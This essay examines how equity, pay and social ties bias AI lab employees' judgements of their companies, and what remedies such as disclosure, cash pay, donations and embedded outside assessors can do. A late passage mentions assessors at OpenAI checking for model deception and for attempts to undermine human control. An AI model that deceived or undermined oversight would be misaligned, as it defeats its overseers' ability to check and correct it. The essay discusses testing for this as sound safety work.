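Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Nell's stake determined her answer and a 15 per cent chance that Tom's determined his. If the friend starts at 50 per cent and hears both, the friend should end up 46 per cent confident that the company is net positive. If Tom had no stake at all, that figure would be 40 per cent. The difference between their stakes is a reason to lean slightly towards Tom, but it is far from settling the question. It should count for even less if the friend found Tom by asking a safety nonprofit for a critic, since the nonprofit would have supplied someone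 like him in any case.

### What is left when both are discounted

The friend can still assess the arguments without knowing what anybody earns. Barnett and colleagues argue that people have made cars and planes safer by building successive versions and fixing what went wrong, and that AI should be no different. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this approach fails for an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, because people must get its goals right before it reaches that point. The dispute is partly about whether there will be a long period in which AI can cause serious trouble but people can still correct it. The friend can look for evidence about this in how recent models behave.

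The friend can also ask people with less at stake. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 people who work on national security. The respondents included retired generals and former senior officials, and 93 per cent had worked on AI policy in some way, according to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 per cent thought the risk of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above the most they would accept while continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

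Most of these people probably don't depend on a lab or a safety nonprofit for their income, so their concern is useful support for a premise that Nell and Tom share. But the question was about AI in general, and a retired general is unlikely to know whether Anthropic has made OpenAI more careful. Such people also have commitments of their own, such as keeping America ahead of China.

Few people know a lot about the labs and have nothing at stake, because people mostly learn about the labs by working in or near them. A journalist who covered the labs for five years would come to depend on sources inside the companies and have a published opinion to defend.

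Ballantyne points out that deans and journal editors deal with this problem by stepping aside from decisions they have a stake in. A government could similarly appoint a panel of capable people with no ties to either side, let them question Nell and Tom, and give them access to the safety reports.

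## Does asking "Would I believe this if I were paid differently?" work?

Nell has no impartial panel to consult, but she can try to imagine being impartial. In the counterfactual incentive test, she asks whether she would reach the same conclusion if she were paid differently or not at all. The test is free and can catch some errors by making people look again at particular facts. It is much worse at revealing whether money has influenced them, because a biased person can easily pass it.

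### Versions of the test

Nell could ask whether she would still approve of the company if she held no shares. She could imagine that a rival lab or a campaign against the labs paid her just as well. She could keep her pay the same and imagine another company doing what hers has done. Or she could imagine hearing the same facts before she joined.

Julia Galef, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, popularised tests like these in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). The blog Astral Codex Ten's review of the book describes the general idea as considering a similar question "under circumstances that would bias you the opposite direction". If your opinion would stay the same, it is probably honest.

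Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* lists five of Galef's tests, none of which involves imagining that you were paid differently. Two are similar to imagining another company in place of your own. In the double standard test, you ask whether you would judge other people's behaviour as you judge your own side's. In the selective sceptic test, you ask how credible you would find a piece of evidence if it supported the other side. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s The Scout Mindset* (2022) gives the example of a Democrat who imagined George W. Bush trying something similar to his own party's plan to abolish the filibuster, and realised that he wouldn't have liked it.

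The outsider test is closer to imagining the facts before joining. Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses* describes someone deciding whether to quit a project by imagining what another person would do if suddenly put in the same situation. A newcomer to Nell's job wouldn't have three years of work to regret but would still get her shares, so the test removes the influence of her history but not of her financial stake. The conformity test, in which you consider whether you would hold an opinion if the people around you didn't, addresses her colleagues' influence instead.

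The name "reversal test", which people sometimes use for all of these, comes from a different idea. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, wanted to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey that offered the same six combinations of price and reliability to two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. About 60 per cent of the customers with more reliable service chose to keep what they had, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep theirs.

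Bostrom and Ord's test applies to anything that can go up or down. If you think safely raising human intelligence would be harmful, you can check that view by considering whether lowering it would be good. If you oppose both changes, you are claiming that the present level happens to be about the best possible, which would be quite a coincidence. You then need to provide "some good reason for supposing that it is so", according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong entry *Reversal test*, though Bostrom and Ord accept that people often can.

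Suppose Nell's company normally tests new models for four weeks. She thinks eight weeks would let rivals overtake it and two would be dangerous. She has a good reason to think four is about right if the safety team has compared several lengths and found few faults after the fourth week, but not if four weeks is just how long the company had before a launch. Nell doesn't have to imagine her own mind with different motives, so this test avoids the main weakness of the others. But it only works for quantities, such as the number of weeks here, and she still has to judge whether her reason is good.

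### Nell's reason for staying

Last spring Nell's company cut a safety test from four weeks to one to release a model before a rival did. Managers said the rival was about to release a less carefully made model anyway. Nell thought the decision was justified. It is one of her reasons for staying, because it fits her belief that the company races only when it has to.

She starts by imagining that her shares are gone, and the decision still seems justified. She learns almost nothing from this, because she has spent three years collecting arguments for the company while holding the shares, and she still has those arguments when she imagines the shares gone. She may now be able to keep her belief without the money, even if she would never have formed it otherwise.

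The question works better if she reverses the incentive and imagines that a campaign against the labs has hired her, on the same salary, to investigate the decision. She would begin by asking which faults the missing three weeks of tests were meant to find, and whether any of them turned up after the release. She realises she has never asked. The exercise reveals a gap in what she knows, though it doesn't settle whether the decision was right. It would have failed if she had imagined an investigator who could think of only weak objections.

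Considering another company takes less imagination. Last year a rival cut a test from four weeks to one and also blamed the competition, and she told her friend at the time that this was reckless. She has applied a double standard unless the two cases differ in a relevant way, which they may. *Book Review* points out that it is reasonable to believe a friend who reports a coyote in the Californian hills and to doubt one who reports a polar bear. Similarly, Nell might have good reason to judge the two companies differently if hers had run the full test on a nearly identical model a month earlier. But she can't excuse the decision by saying that her company is the responsible one, because the decision is part of the evidence about whether it is.

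Finally, she imagines hearing about the one-week test before she applied, and thinks she would have been shocked. Since then she has accepted a three-week test and then a two-week one, so one week no longer seemed like a big change. This version of the question reveals a gradual drop in her standards. But she may also have learned something since, such as that most faults show up in the first few days, and she is relying on her memory of what she used to think.

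Suppose the managers were wrong and the rival had no model ready to release. Nell would not discover this from any of the versions, because in each she imagines a different employee, employer or date and keeps the facts as she understands them. She could find the error only by checking what the rival was doing.

### Why a biased person can pass

When Nell predicts what an impartial version of herself would think, she uses her own sense of which arguments are good. If her stake has distorted that sense, it will distort the prediction too. For the same reason, the pilot short of oxygen can't check her sums by doing them again.

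She is also likely to look for bias in the wrong place. Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, found that people judging their own bias relied more on introspection than on their behaviour. They did not do this when judging other people, and they thought the difference was appropriate. But bias tends to work unconsciously (Pronin, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*), so Nell would learn more by looking at her behaviour. For instance, she could count how many articles by critics and how many by defenders she has checked for mistakes.

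People can learn to distrust introspection. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of student notes, Pronin and Kugler had some students read an article about how much of human behaviour is automatic, and those students no longer rated themselves as less biased than others. But admitting to being as biased as everyone else doesn't by itself make a person less biased.

The question is also ambiguous. If nobody had ever paid Nell to work at the lab, she would probably not believe in the company, but she would not have seen its test results either, so this comparison overstates the influence of pay. She could instead imagine the same history with only her pay changed. But that history includes which articles she looked up and which she ignored, including any she ignored because of her shares, so this comparison understates the influence of pay.

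If she passes and takes this as proof that she is unbiased, she may end up worse off than if she had never asked. Earlier, a 30 per cent chance that her stake had determined her answer meant she should be about 61 per cent confident that the company is net positive, instead of 70. Suppose 95 per cent of people whose stake had no effect would pass the test, and so would 85 per cent of people whose stake determined their answer. Passing should then raise her confidence by only about half a percentage point, but if she decides she has ruled out bias, she will go back to 70. Failing should change her confidence more, lowering it to about 56 per cent. These pass rates are invented, but any test that most biased people pass will give a similar result.

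### What experiments have found

Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether people with a financial stake judge better after imagining that they were paid differently. It would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could pay advisers a commission on one of two investments, ask half of them to imagine that the commission was on the other, and see whether that half gave advice closer to that of advisers with no commission.

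The closest available evidence on imagining a stake away comes from Spamann's mock Supreme Court arguments. In two of the semesters, a random half of the students saw a message before predicting the winner that reminded them they had been advocates and asked for their opinion as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the message and 31 among those who had also learned their roles in class but didn't see it. That difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives no reason to expect a moderate benefit from the message, but it could have missed one, because only 51 of the students who had argued a side saw it.

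Asking people to think about specific evidence has worked better. In one of two experiments in *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), people with firm views on capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. They showed less bias when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated the same study as highly if it had come out the other way, but not when told to be fair and impartial. This question is very close to Galef's selective sceptic test, and it makes people examine the study instead of their own motives.

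Babcock and colleagues tried something similar with people who had a stake in the outcome. They used the Texas motorcycle case and MBA students whose course grades depended on the deal they reached. After reading the file, students in 23 of the 49 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $21,783 | $4,676 |
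| Pairs who settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average pretend legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Among the pairs who had listed weaknesses, the defendant was about as likely as the plaintiff to guess the higher award, so the bias had more or less disappeared. In earlier experiments, the researchers had only told people about the bias, and this changed neither their guesses nor how often they settled. These people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

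Later studies have been less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky gave half of their 468 law students a similar instruction. Without it, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted an award about $8,200 higher than the defendant's lawyers did. With it, they predicted an award about $3,100 lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the instruction hardly changed what students thought was a fair settlement, with the two sides about $16,400 apart without it and $15,700 apart with it. If the same is true of Nell, listing her company's weaknesses might improve her prediction of whether it will keep a promise, but not her judgement of how much risk is acceptable in exchange for better medical scans.

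Practising lawyers with real cases did not benefit from listing reasons they might fail. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked 481 American lawyers for the least they hoped to achieve in a case and how likely they were to achieve it. The researchers first asked 212 of them why they might fail. Those lawyers were 64 per cent confident on average, the same as the others, and lawyers in both groups who started out confident were too confident. The researchers suggest that people who are more invested in a real case may be harder to debias. The kind of reasons the lawyers listed may also matter, since only 3 per cent of the first reasons they gave concerned the skill, experience or preparation of the lawyers on either side. Nell might similarly list China, investors and the price of computer chips as threats to her company's good record, and leave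 out the possibility that its own staff are fooling themselves.

Other experiments have found partial effects or none. Jeklic (2023), in *Can you trust your lawyer's call?*, tested 166 people in the role of legal advisers. Warning them of the bias, asking them to take the other side's perspective and having them make a second estimate reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, students acting as expert witnesses for the prosecution or the defence in a child abuse case continued to favour the side that had hired them, even after being told to consider arguments for and against. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) had Swedish judges give reasons for and against when they assessed a witness. This helped the 239 professional judges slightly and the 372 lay judges not at all, though neither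 group was very biased to begin with.

Listing the best evidence against her company therefore seems worth Nell's time, but she shouldn't assume that doing so has removed her bias. She has far more at stake than a student with a course grade, and her position is more like that of the practising lawyers.

### Anthropic's interview question

Anthropic has asked a question of this kind in its culture interview. One applicant told Mills that an interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. A former employee said the company suggests questions to its interviewers without fully scripting them, which may be why other applicants remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the stock question was not always part of the interview, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing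 employers, suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025.

The right answer is obvious, especially to candidates who have paid for coaching. Suppose 95 per cent of candidates who care mainly about safety say they could accept the loss, and so do 85 per cent of those who care mainly about money. If the interviewer initially thinks a candidate is equally likely to be either, that answer should raise their estimate of the chance that the candidate cares mainly about safety from 50 per cent to only 53.

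The question could even count against honest people. An anonymous Blind user wrote that they admitted to an interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". This is a single account, and the interviewer may have disliked something else. But almost anybody would be unhappy to lose a fortune, and they could still support the decision that caused the loss.

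A sincere answer is also weak evidence about bias. Candidates don't have shares yet, so they are predicting how they would feel about losing money they have never had. And someone could be willing to give up everything for safety, but their stake could keep them from ever believing that the company has become dangerous enough to require it. Nell might pass the interview honestly, keep her promise for the rest of her career, and still approve every rushed release.

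Mills reports that interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. This question is better because it is about behaviour and the interviewer can ask for details. Interviewers could also make the right answer less obvious. *Book Review* repeats Galef's story that when an adviser agreed with Barack Obama, as president he would sometimes pretend to have changed his mind and ask the adviser to explain why they held the view. An Anthropic interviewer could ask for the best argument that the company shouldn't exist. Whatever they say about the stock, a candidate who can give only a weak argument has probably not thought hard about the question.

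### Written conditions for leaving

Nell could do more to protect her judgement by writing down now what would make her leave and giving her friend a copy. She might write that she will resign if the company releases a model without disclosing that it failed one of the company's own safety tests, or if the company shortens a test to less than two weeks twice in a year.

The conditions need to be specific enough for someone else to tell whether the company has met them. If she wrote that she would leave when the company stopped caring about safety, she would have to rely on her own judgement to decide whether it had. The conditions also need to be ones that could plausibly happen. A condition with a one in a thousand chance of coming true would let her feel principled without putting anything at risk. Because she already has a stake, she may choose lenient conditions without noticing, so it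 would help to ask Tom which ones he would find convincing.

The lawyers' results show why Nell should put this in writing. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that the lawyers met the goals they had stated beforehand in 57 per cent of cases. But when the researchers asked the lawyers without reminding them of those goals, 66 per cent said they had succeeded. Two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the result. Nell could likewise forget where she had meant to draw the line and be satisfied with wherever the company ended up.

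If the company meets one of her conditions, she might still have a good reason to stay. For example, she may have learned that a new method finds the same faults in half the time. But she would have to explain this to a friend who has the original list. Carlsmith's account of his doubts before he joined Anthropic could serve the same purpose as the list.

### Dated forecasts and hidden names

Nell could also make forecasts with dates attached. Suppose she lists ten safety commitments that her company is due to keep within a year and gives each a 90 per cent chance, and the company keeps six. One common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, and take the average. A lower score is better. Hers is

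(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50 per cent every time. If each commitment had an independent 90 per cent chance of being kept, the company would have kept six or fewer only about once in 80 times, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Nell can make the same kind of forecasts about a rival to find out whether she favours her employer or is overconfident in general. Overconfidence is common among people who have a side. UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* reports that lawyers who were at least 86 per cent sure of meeting their goals did so only 70 per cent of the time. If Nell is too optimistic about her own company but accurate about the rival, her loyalty or her shares are a likely cause. Her forecasts can show how far to trust her on the parts that people can check, though not whether the company is net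 positive.

She could test for a double standard by judging evidence with the company's name hidden. Her friend might collect descriptions of ten safety decisions, five from her company and five from rivals, remove the names and ask her to rate them. That way, she wouldn't have to imagine how she would judge another company. But after three years at her company, she would recognise most of its decisions.

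A group of employees could avoid this problem by judging an invented decision. Suppose 40 engineers at the lab read the same description of a shortened safety test, but a random half are told that their own company shortened it and the other half that a rival did. If 14 of the 20 in the first group call the decision acceptable and only 6 of the 20 in the second do, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 40 times. The engineers might reasonably trust their own company's account of events more than a rival's, so the description should say that outside testers have confirmed every fact in it.

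## Does disclosing, donating or refusing equity remove the problem?

Nell could tell people about her shares, give them away or refuse to take any more, instead of testing her judgement. Her company could also let people who own no shares in it make some of its judgements.

Disclosing, donating or refusing equity can help by making Nell's belief more accurate or by giving her friend more reason to trust it. If she sold all her shares but went on thinking as before, her friend might trust her more even though her judgement hadn't improved.

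### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by having students guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 students were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. The others saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and then guessed. They earned more for closer guesses.

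Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. The rest earned more when it was too high, and the researchers printed this incentive in bold under the advice from about half of them. All the advisers then gave a private estimate and could win up to $2 for accuracy. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
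|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by another $4. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have felt exaggerating was fair once the listener had been warned, or may have expected the listener to discount their advice and exaggerated to make up for it.

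Listeners discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more after a disclosure, a difference that could have been due to chance. Their average guess was almost exactly right, but only because their tendency to undervalue the jars happened to offset the inflated advice. Individual guesses were further from the truth than without disclosure.

A second experiment, with 261 people, used houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a reason to push the price up suggested about $236,000 if nobody disclosed the conflict and $255,000 if they had to disclose it themselves. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, later repeated this experiment and also found that disclosure made the advice more biased. She found little sign that disclosure changed listeners' estimates, but when she combined the two experiments, listeners earned less with disclosure than without it.

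The most relevant result for Nell is that the advisers' private estimates in the first experiment were nearly the same with and without disclosure. Disclosure led them to exaggerate more, knowingly, and didn't improve their judgement. If Nell sincerely believes in her company, telling her friend about her shares may not tempt her to exaggerate, but it won't correct her belief either.

### What listeners do with a disclosure

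A disclosure can also put pressure on the person who hears it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry in which a man offered passengers a choice between $5 and a lottery worth less than that on average. Only 8 per cent chose the lottery when he made no recommendation, and 20 per cent did when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, they trusted him less, but 42 per cent chose it. Passengers didn't want to deprive him of his bonus or suggest that he was biased.

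This pressure depends on who discloses the conflict. In another of Sah's experiments, 84 per cent of people followed plainly bad advice when the adviser told them about the conflict in person, compared with 52 per cent when they learned about it from someone else. Nell's friend might therefore judge her answer more freely after reading about employees' shares in a newspaper than after hearing about them from Nell over dinner.

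Disclosing a bias sometimes makes people trust an adviser more. Sah and colleagues showed about 450 men a video of a surgeon discussing treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to being biased towards surgery, 74 per cent of the men chose surgery, compared with 65 per cent when he didn't, apparently because the admission made him sound like an expert. An AI lab employee who says "I work there, so I'm biased" could have the same effect on listeners.

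In real life, disclosure may make no difference. A trial at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, included about 1,900 patients whose doctors had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. The hospital sent some of them a letter disclosing the ties before their appointments. Afterwards, 57 per cent of those sent the letter knew about the ties, but they trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did. Sah suspects they wanted to keep trusting a doctor who would be hard to replace.

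Some experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Sah found that it improved advice in professions with a strong norm of putting clients first, and others found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advisers or see their record. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) object that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. For instance, advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so those who gave a figure outside it were exposed when the value was revealed. Disclosure may deter that sort of lie, but Nell isn't lying, and nor is a doctor who honestly thinks that a sponsor's drug is best. Nell's friend also can't check her record, because nobody will announce whether the company was net positive.

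Disclosure is still useful to a listener who didn't know about the stake and knows roughly how to use the information. If the friend had taken Nell for a disinterested expert, learning about her shares should lower the friend's confidence from 70 per cent to about 61, by the earlier estimate. If the friend went back to 50, they would be ignoring good information. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments on this risk, with 1,766 people, using advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict. Sah calls the loss of trust in such advisers a "disclosure penalty".

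### Holden Karnofsky's disclosures

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has often disclosed his stake in the company. He has written that he regularly opens meetings by mentioning the conflict of interest if the other person might not know about it. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the think tank, partly to end confusion about his role in Open Philanthropy's grants. A reader replied that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development, and asked whether he would do anything about it.

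Karnofsky answered that his wife had no plans to sell all her shares. It was her decision, and the shares carried voting rights, so giving them up could affect who controlled the company. He also thought selling would hardly reduce his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president, "equity or no". He added that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect.

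His point about marriage is a good one, because few people could calmly conclude that their spouse's life's work was making the world more dangerous, even if the spouse had never owned a share. A listener who knew only about the money might wrongly think that selling the shares would make him impartial.

In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable (Fortune, 2025). That July, Rob Wiblin asked him in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* whether the family's stake biased him. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said he had never cared much about money, but didn't expect anyone to believe this. He said listeners should not trust him, and should instead consider whether his arguments made sense,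 what he might know that they didn't, and how his views might be distorted.

Disclosure is honest, but it leaves listeners to work out for themselves how far to trust the speaker. Wiblin pointed out that people often lack the information to judge a lab's decisions. Karnofsky agreed, and said that people who know more usually have "weird incentives of their own".

Disclosures also go out of date. Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, but sixteen months later each founder's shares were worth about $19.9 billion. Karnofsky has said he won't disclose the exact amount because readers don't need it, but that is true only if a $20 billion stake biases people about as much as a $20 million one.

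### Cash instead of shares

Adam Scholl's *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) proposes that AI labs pay cash instead of equity to the employees who decide whether a new model is safe to release. Labs pay nearly all their staff partly in shares, including these evaluators. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so an evaluator who raises the alarm could lose a lot of money.

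A large lab could easily afford to pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. If 50 evaluators each received $1 million in shares a year, replacing those shares would take $50 million a year in cash, a small sum for a company worth $1.5 trillion. A young company with little cash would find it much harder.

Recruiting evaluators is a bigger difficulty. Shares worth $1 million when an evaluator joins might be worth $10 million three years later, so evaluators paid in cash instead could end up with much less than equally able colleagues who build the models. The lab could narrow the gap by paying evaluators in a broad fund of other companies' shares. It would also have to forbid them to buy its own shares, which anyone can now do in Anthropic's case.

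Scholl asked Carlsmith in a comment why he felt comfortable taking equity in Anthropic. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real. He said shares could bias his judgement about what was safe and, even if he judged the risk correctly, could give him a reason to want something that was bad for the world. He agreed that refusing the shares "would indeed go far" towards solving the problem.

He decided to take the shares anyway, at least for now. He could give away a lot of the money, and he also wanted security, freedom to choose later jobs, and money for his own projects, his family and perhaps children. He said that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He was unsure what the general rule should be. If safety staff earned much less than everyone else, researchers who cared about both safety and money might choose to work on making models more powerful instead. He planned to keep discussing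 the question with colleagues and friends, and to give up the shares if his role or the situation changed.

Carlsmith's reasons are sensible, but his plan leaves him to judge whether the shares have become a problem, and the shares may bias that judgment. Some of his advisers will hold the same shares. He could reduce the risk of bias by writing down now which changes would make him sell, as Nell might do with her conditions for resigning.

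Refusing shares can also make an employee less persuasive inside the company. In the same discussion, somebody pointed out that an employee who owns shares can tell colleagues that slowing down is right even though it would hurt them all equally, which an employee with nothing to lose can't say. But outsiders can rarely tell what is in a company's interest, so they may be more reassured by someone who has no shares.

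Refusing equity would not end Nell's financial stake, because she would still have a salary and a position to protect. Carlsmith noted that an employee without equity might still avoid annoying people for fear of losing their salary. Refusing equity also wouldn't affect her friendships.

The more of Nell's bias comes from the shares, the more her friend should trust her if she refuses them. If refusing them cut the chance that a stake had determined her answer from 30 per cent to 10, her "yes" should leave the friend 66 per cent confident instead of 61. If her colleagues were the main influence and refusing the shares cut the chance only to 25 per cent, the friend should be 62 per cent confident. Giving up the shares now might not change Nell's own belief at all, because she formed it while she held them.

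### Giving the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which Fore says could be worth more than $100 billion. If each founder's shares are worth $19.9 billion, each would give away about $15.9 billion and keep about $4 billion. If the share price then fell by 10 per cent, a founder would lose $400 million and the charities would lose $1.6 billion, and the founder would still have a reason to care about the full $2 billion.

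The pledge also does little to change how the founders can live, since $4 billion buys much the same life as $20 billion. An ordinary employee who gave away 80 per cent of $10 million would reduce their personal stake much more. Pledged money also hasn't been given away yet, and some pledges aren't legally binding. Karnofsky has said his wife's is not, though some other employees have made binding ones.

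Even so, wanting money for charity differs from wanting it for oneself. Suppose that delaying a model would save 10,000 lives in expectation but cost Nell $2 million of her shares. If she meant to spend the money on herself, she would have a selfish reason to oppose the delay. If she meant to give it to a charity that saves a life for every $5,000, she would still want the delay, because the $2 million would save only 400 lives. Giving the money away therefore largely solves the second of Carlsmith's problems, because it brings what is good for Nell's plans much closer to what is good for the world.

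Donation does not solve the first problem. Nell still has to estimate how many lives the delay would save, and she would be glad to find that the number was small, because then the company could release the model and the charity could have its money. Donation may even make this bias harder to notice, because an engineer has no reason to feel ashamed of hoping to pay for malaria treatment, and so may be less suspicious of her reasoning than if she were hoping for a bigger house.

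Anthropic matches donations of equity, which may give an employee who cares a lot about the charities a greater stake in the company's success than she had before. One employee has written that the company gives three dollars for each dollar that early staff donate, on up to half of their equity, and matches later staff one for one on up to a quarter. Under the terms for early staff, $5 million in donated shares would bring charities $20 million.

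Giving the shares away immediately would work better than promising them, provided the charity sold them and put the proceeds elsewhere. If the company then failed, the cause would lose nothing. At present, rules on when staff may sell make this difficult for most of their shares. A donor who expected further grants of shares would also still have a reason to hope for a high price.

### Assessors inside the labs

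A lab can ask outsiders to judge instead of trying to make its employees impartial. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators, meaning that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace.

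Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

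METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. This protects readers, because they at least know that something is missing. But they can't check the argument themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and motivated reasoning can most easily affect how people interpret evidence of that kind.

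OpenAI followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually prevent people from moving straight from assessing a company to working for it. This is sensible because a job offer from a lab could be worth millions to an assessor.

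The access is narrower than an employee's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. Sam Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that OpenAI did it voluntarily.

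Assessors have stakes of their own. An assessor that earns fees from a lab has a reason to keep the lab happy, as an auditor does with its client. One that depends on donations from people who worry about AI is in Tom's position. Apollo Research also offers a product for monitoring AI agents, so the AI companies it assesses may become its customers. Any assessor could lose its access, and much of its importance, if a lab stopped inviting it back.

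In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Gyges cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

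Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the concern. The point about friendship remains, and working in the same office could make that problem worse. Transluce's six weeks limit the time for making friends, but also for learning how the company works. A lab could keep its assessors for longer and replace a few every six months, so that some always knew the company well and others were new.

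Even an imperfect assessor's report can be better evidence than Nell's answer. Suppose an assessor would judge correctly 85 per cent of the time whether the company tests its models carefully, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a stake determines its answer. A favourable report should raise the friend's confidence from 50 per cent to 79 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for Nell's "yes" earlier. But neither METR nor OpenAI's four assessors are judging whether a lab is net positive.

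### Which remedy reaches which stake

The remedies appear here in order of how much of the problem they reach. "Belonging" covers friends, status and self-image.

| Remedy | Money | Belonging | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors without shares | Removes the shares, but fees or donors may remain | Weakens it, unless the assessors are friends of the staff | Avoids the lab's hiring, but the lab picks the assessor |
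| Cash instead of shares | Removes the shares but not the salary | Leaves it alone | May make it worse if total pay falls |
| Donating shares | Removes personal gain, but not hopes for the charity | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Disclosure | Leaves it in place and warns the listener | Could warn the listener, but people seldom mention it | Leaves it alone |

Cutting pay could make selection worse because high pay attracts people who don't believe in the company, as in the earlier hiring example. A lab that paid its evaluators much less might end up with a team that held no shares but agreed almost completely about the company. Scholl's proposal avoids this if the cash is generous enough.

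Belonging is the hardest stake to remove, since nobody can undo three years of friendships. Nell could at least disclose it by telling her friend, "My husband and most of my friends work there," which a statement about shares would leave out.

The labs could also do more about how assessors are chosen. Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own, and a company will naturally prefer people it finds reasonable. If Anthropic let its critics nominate two of the six people at its desks, Tom would find a favourable report much harder to dismiss.
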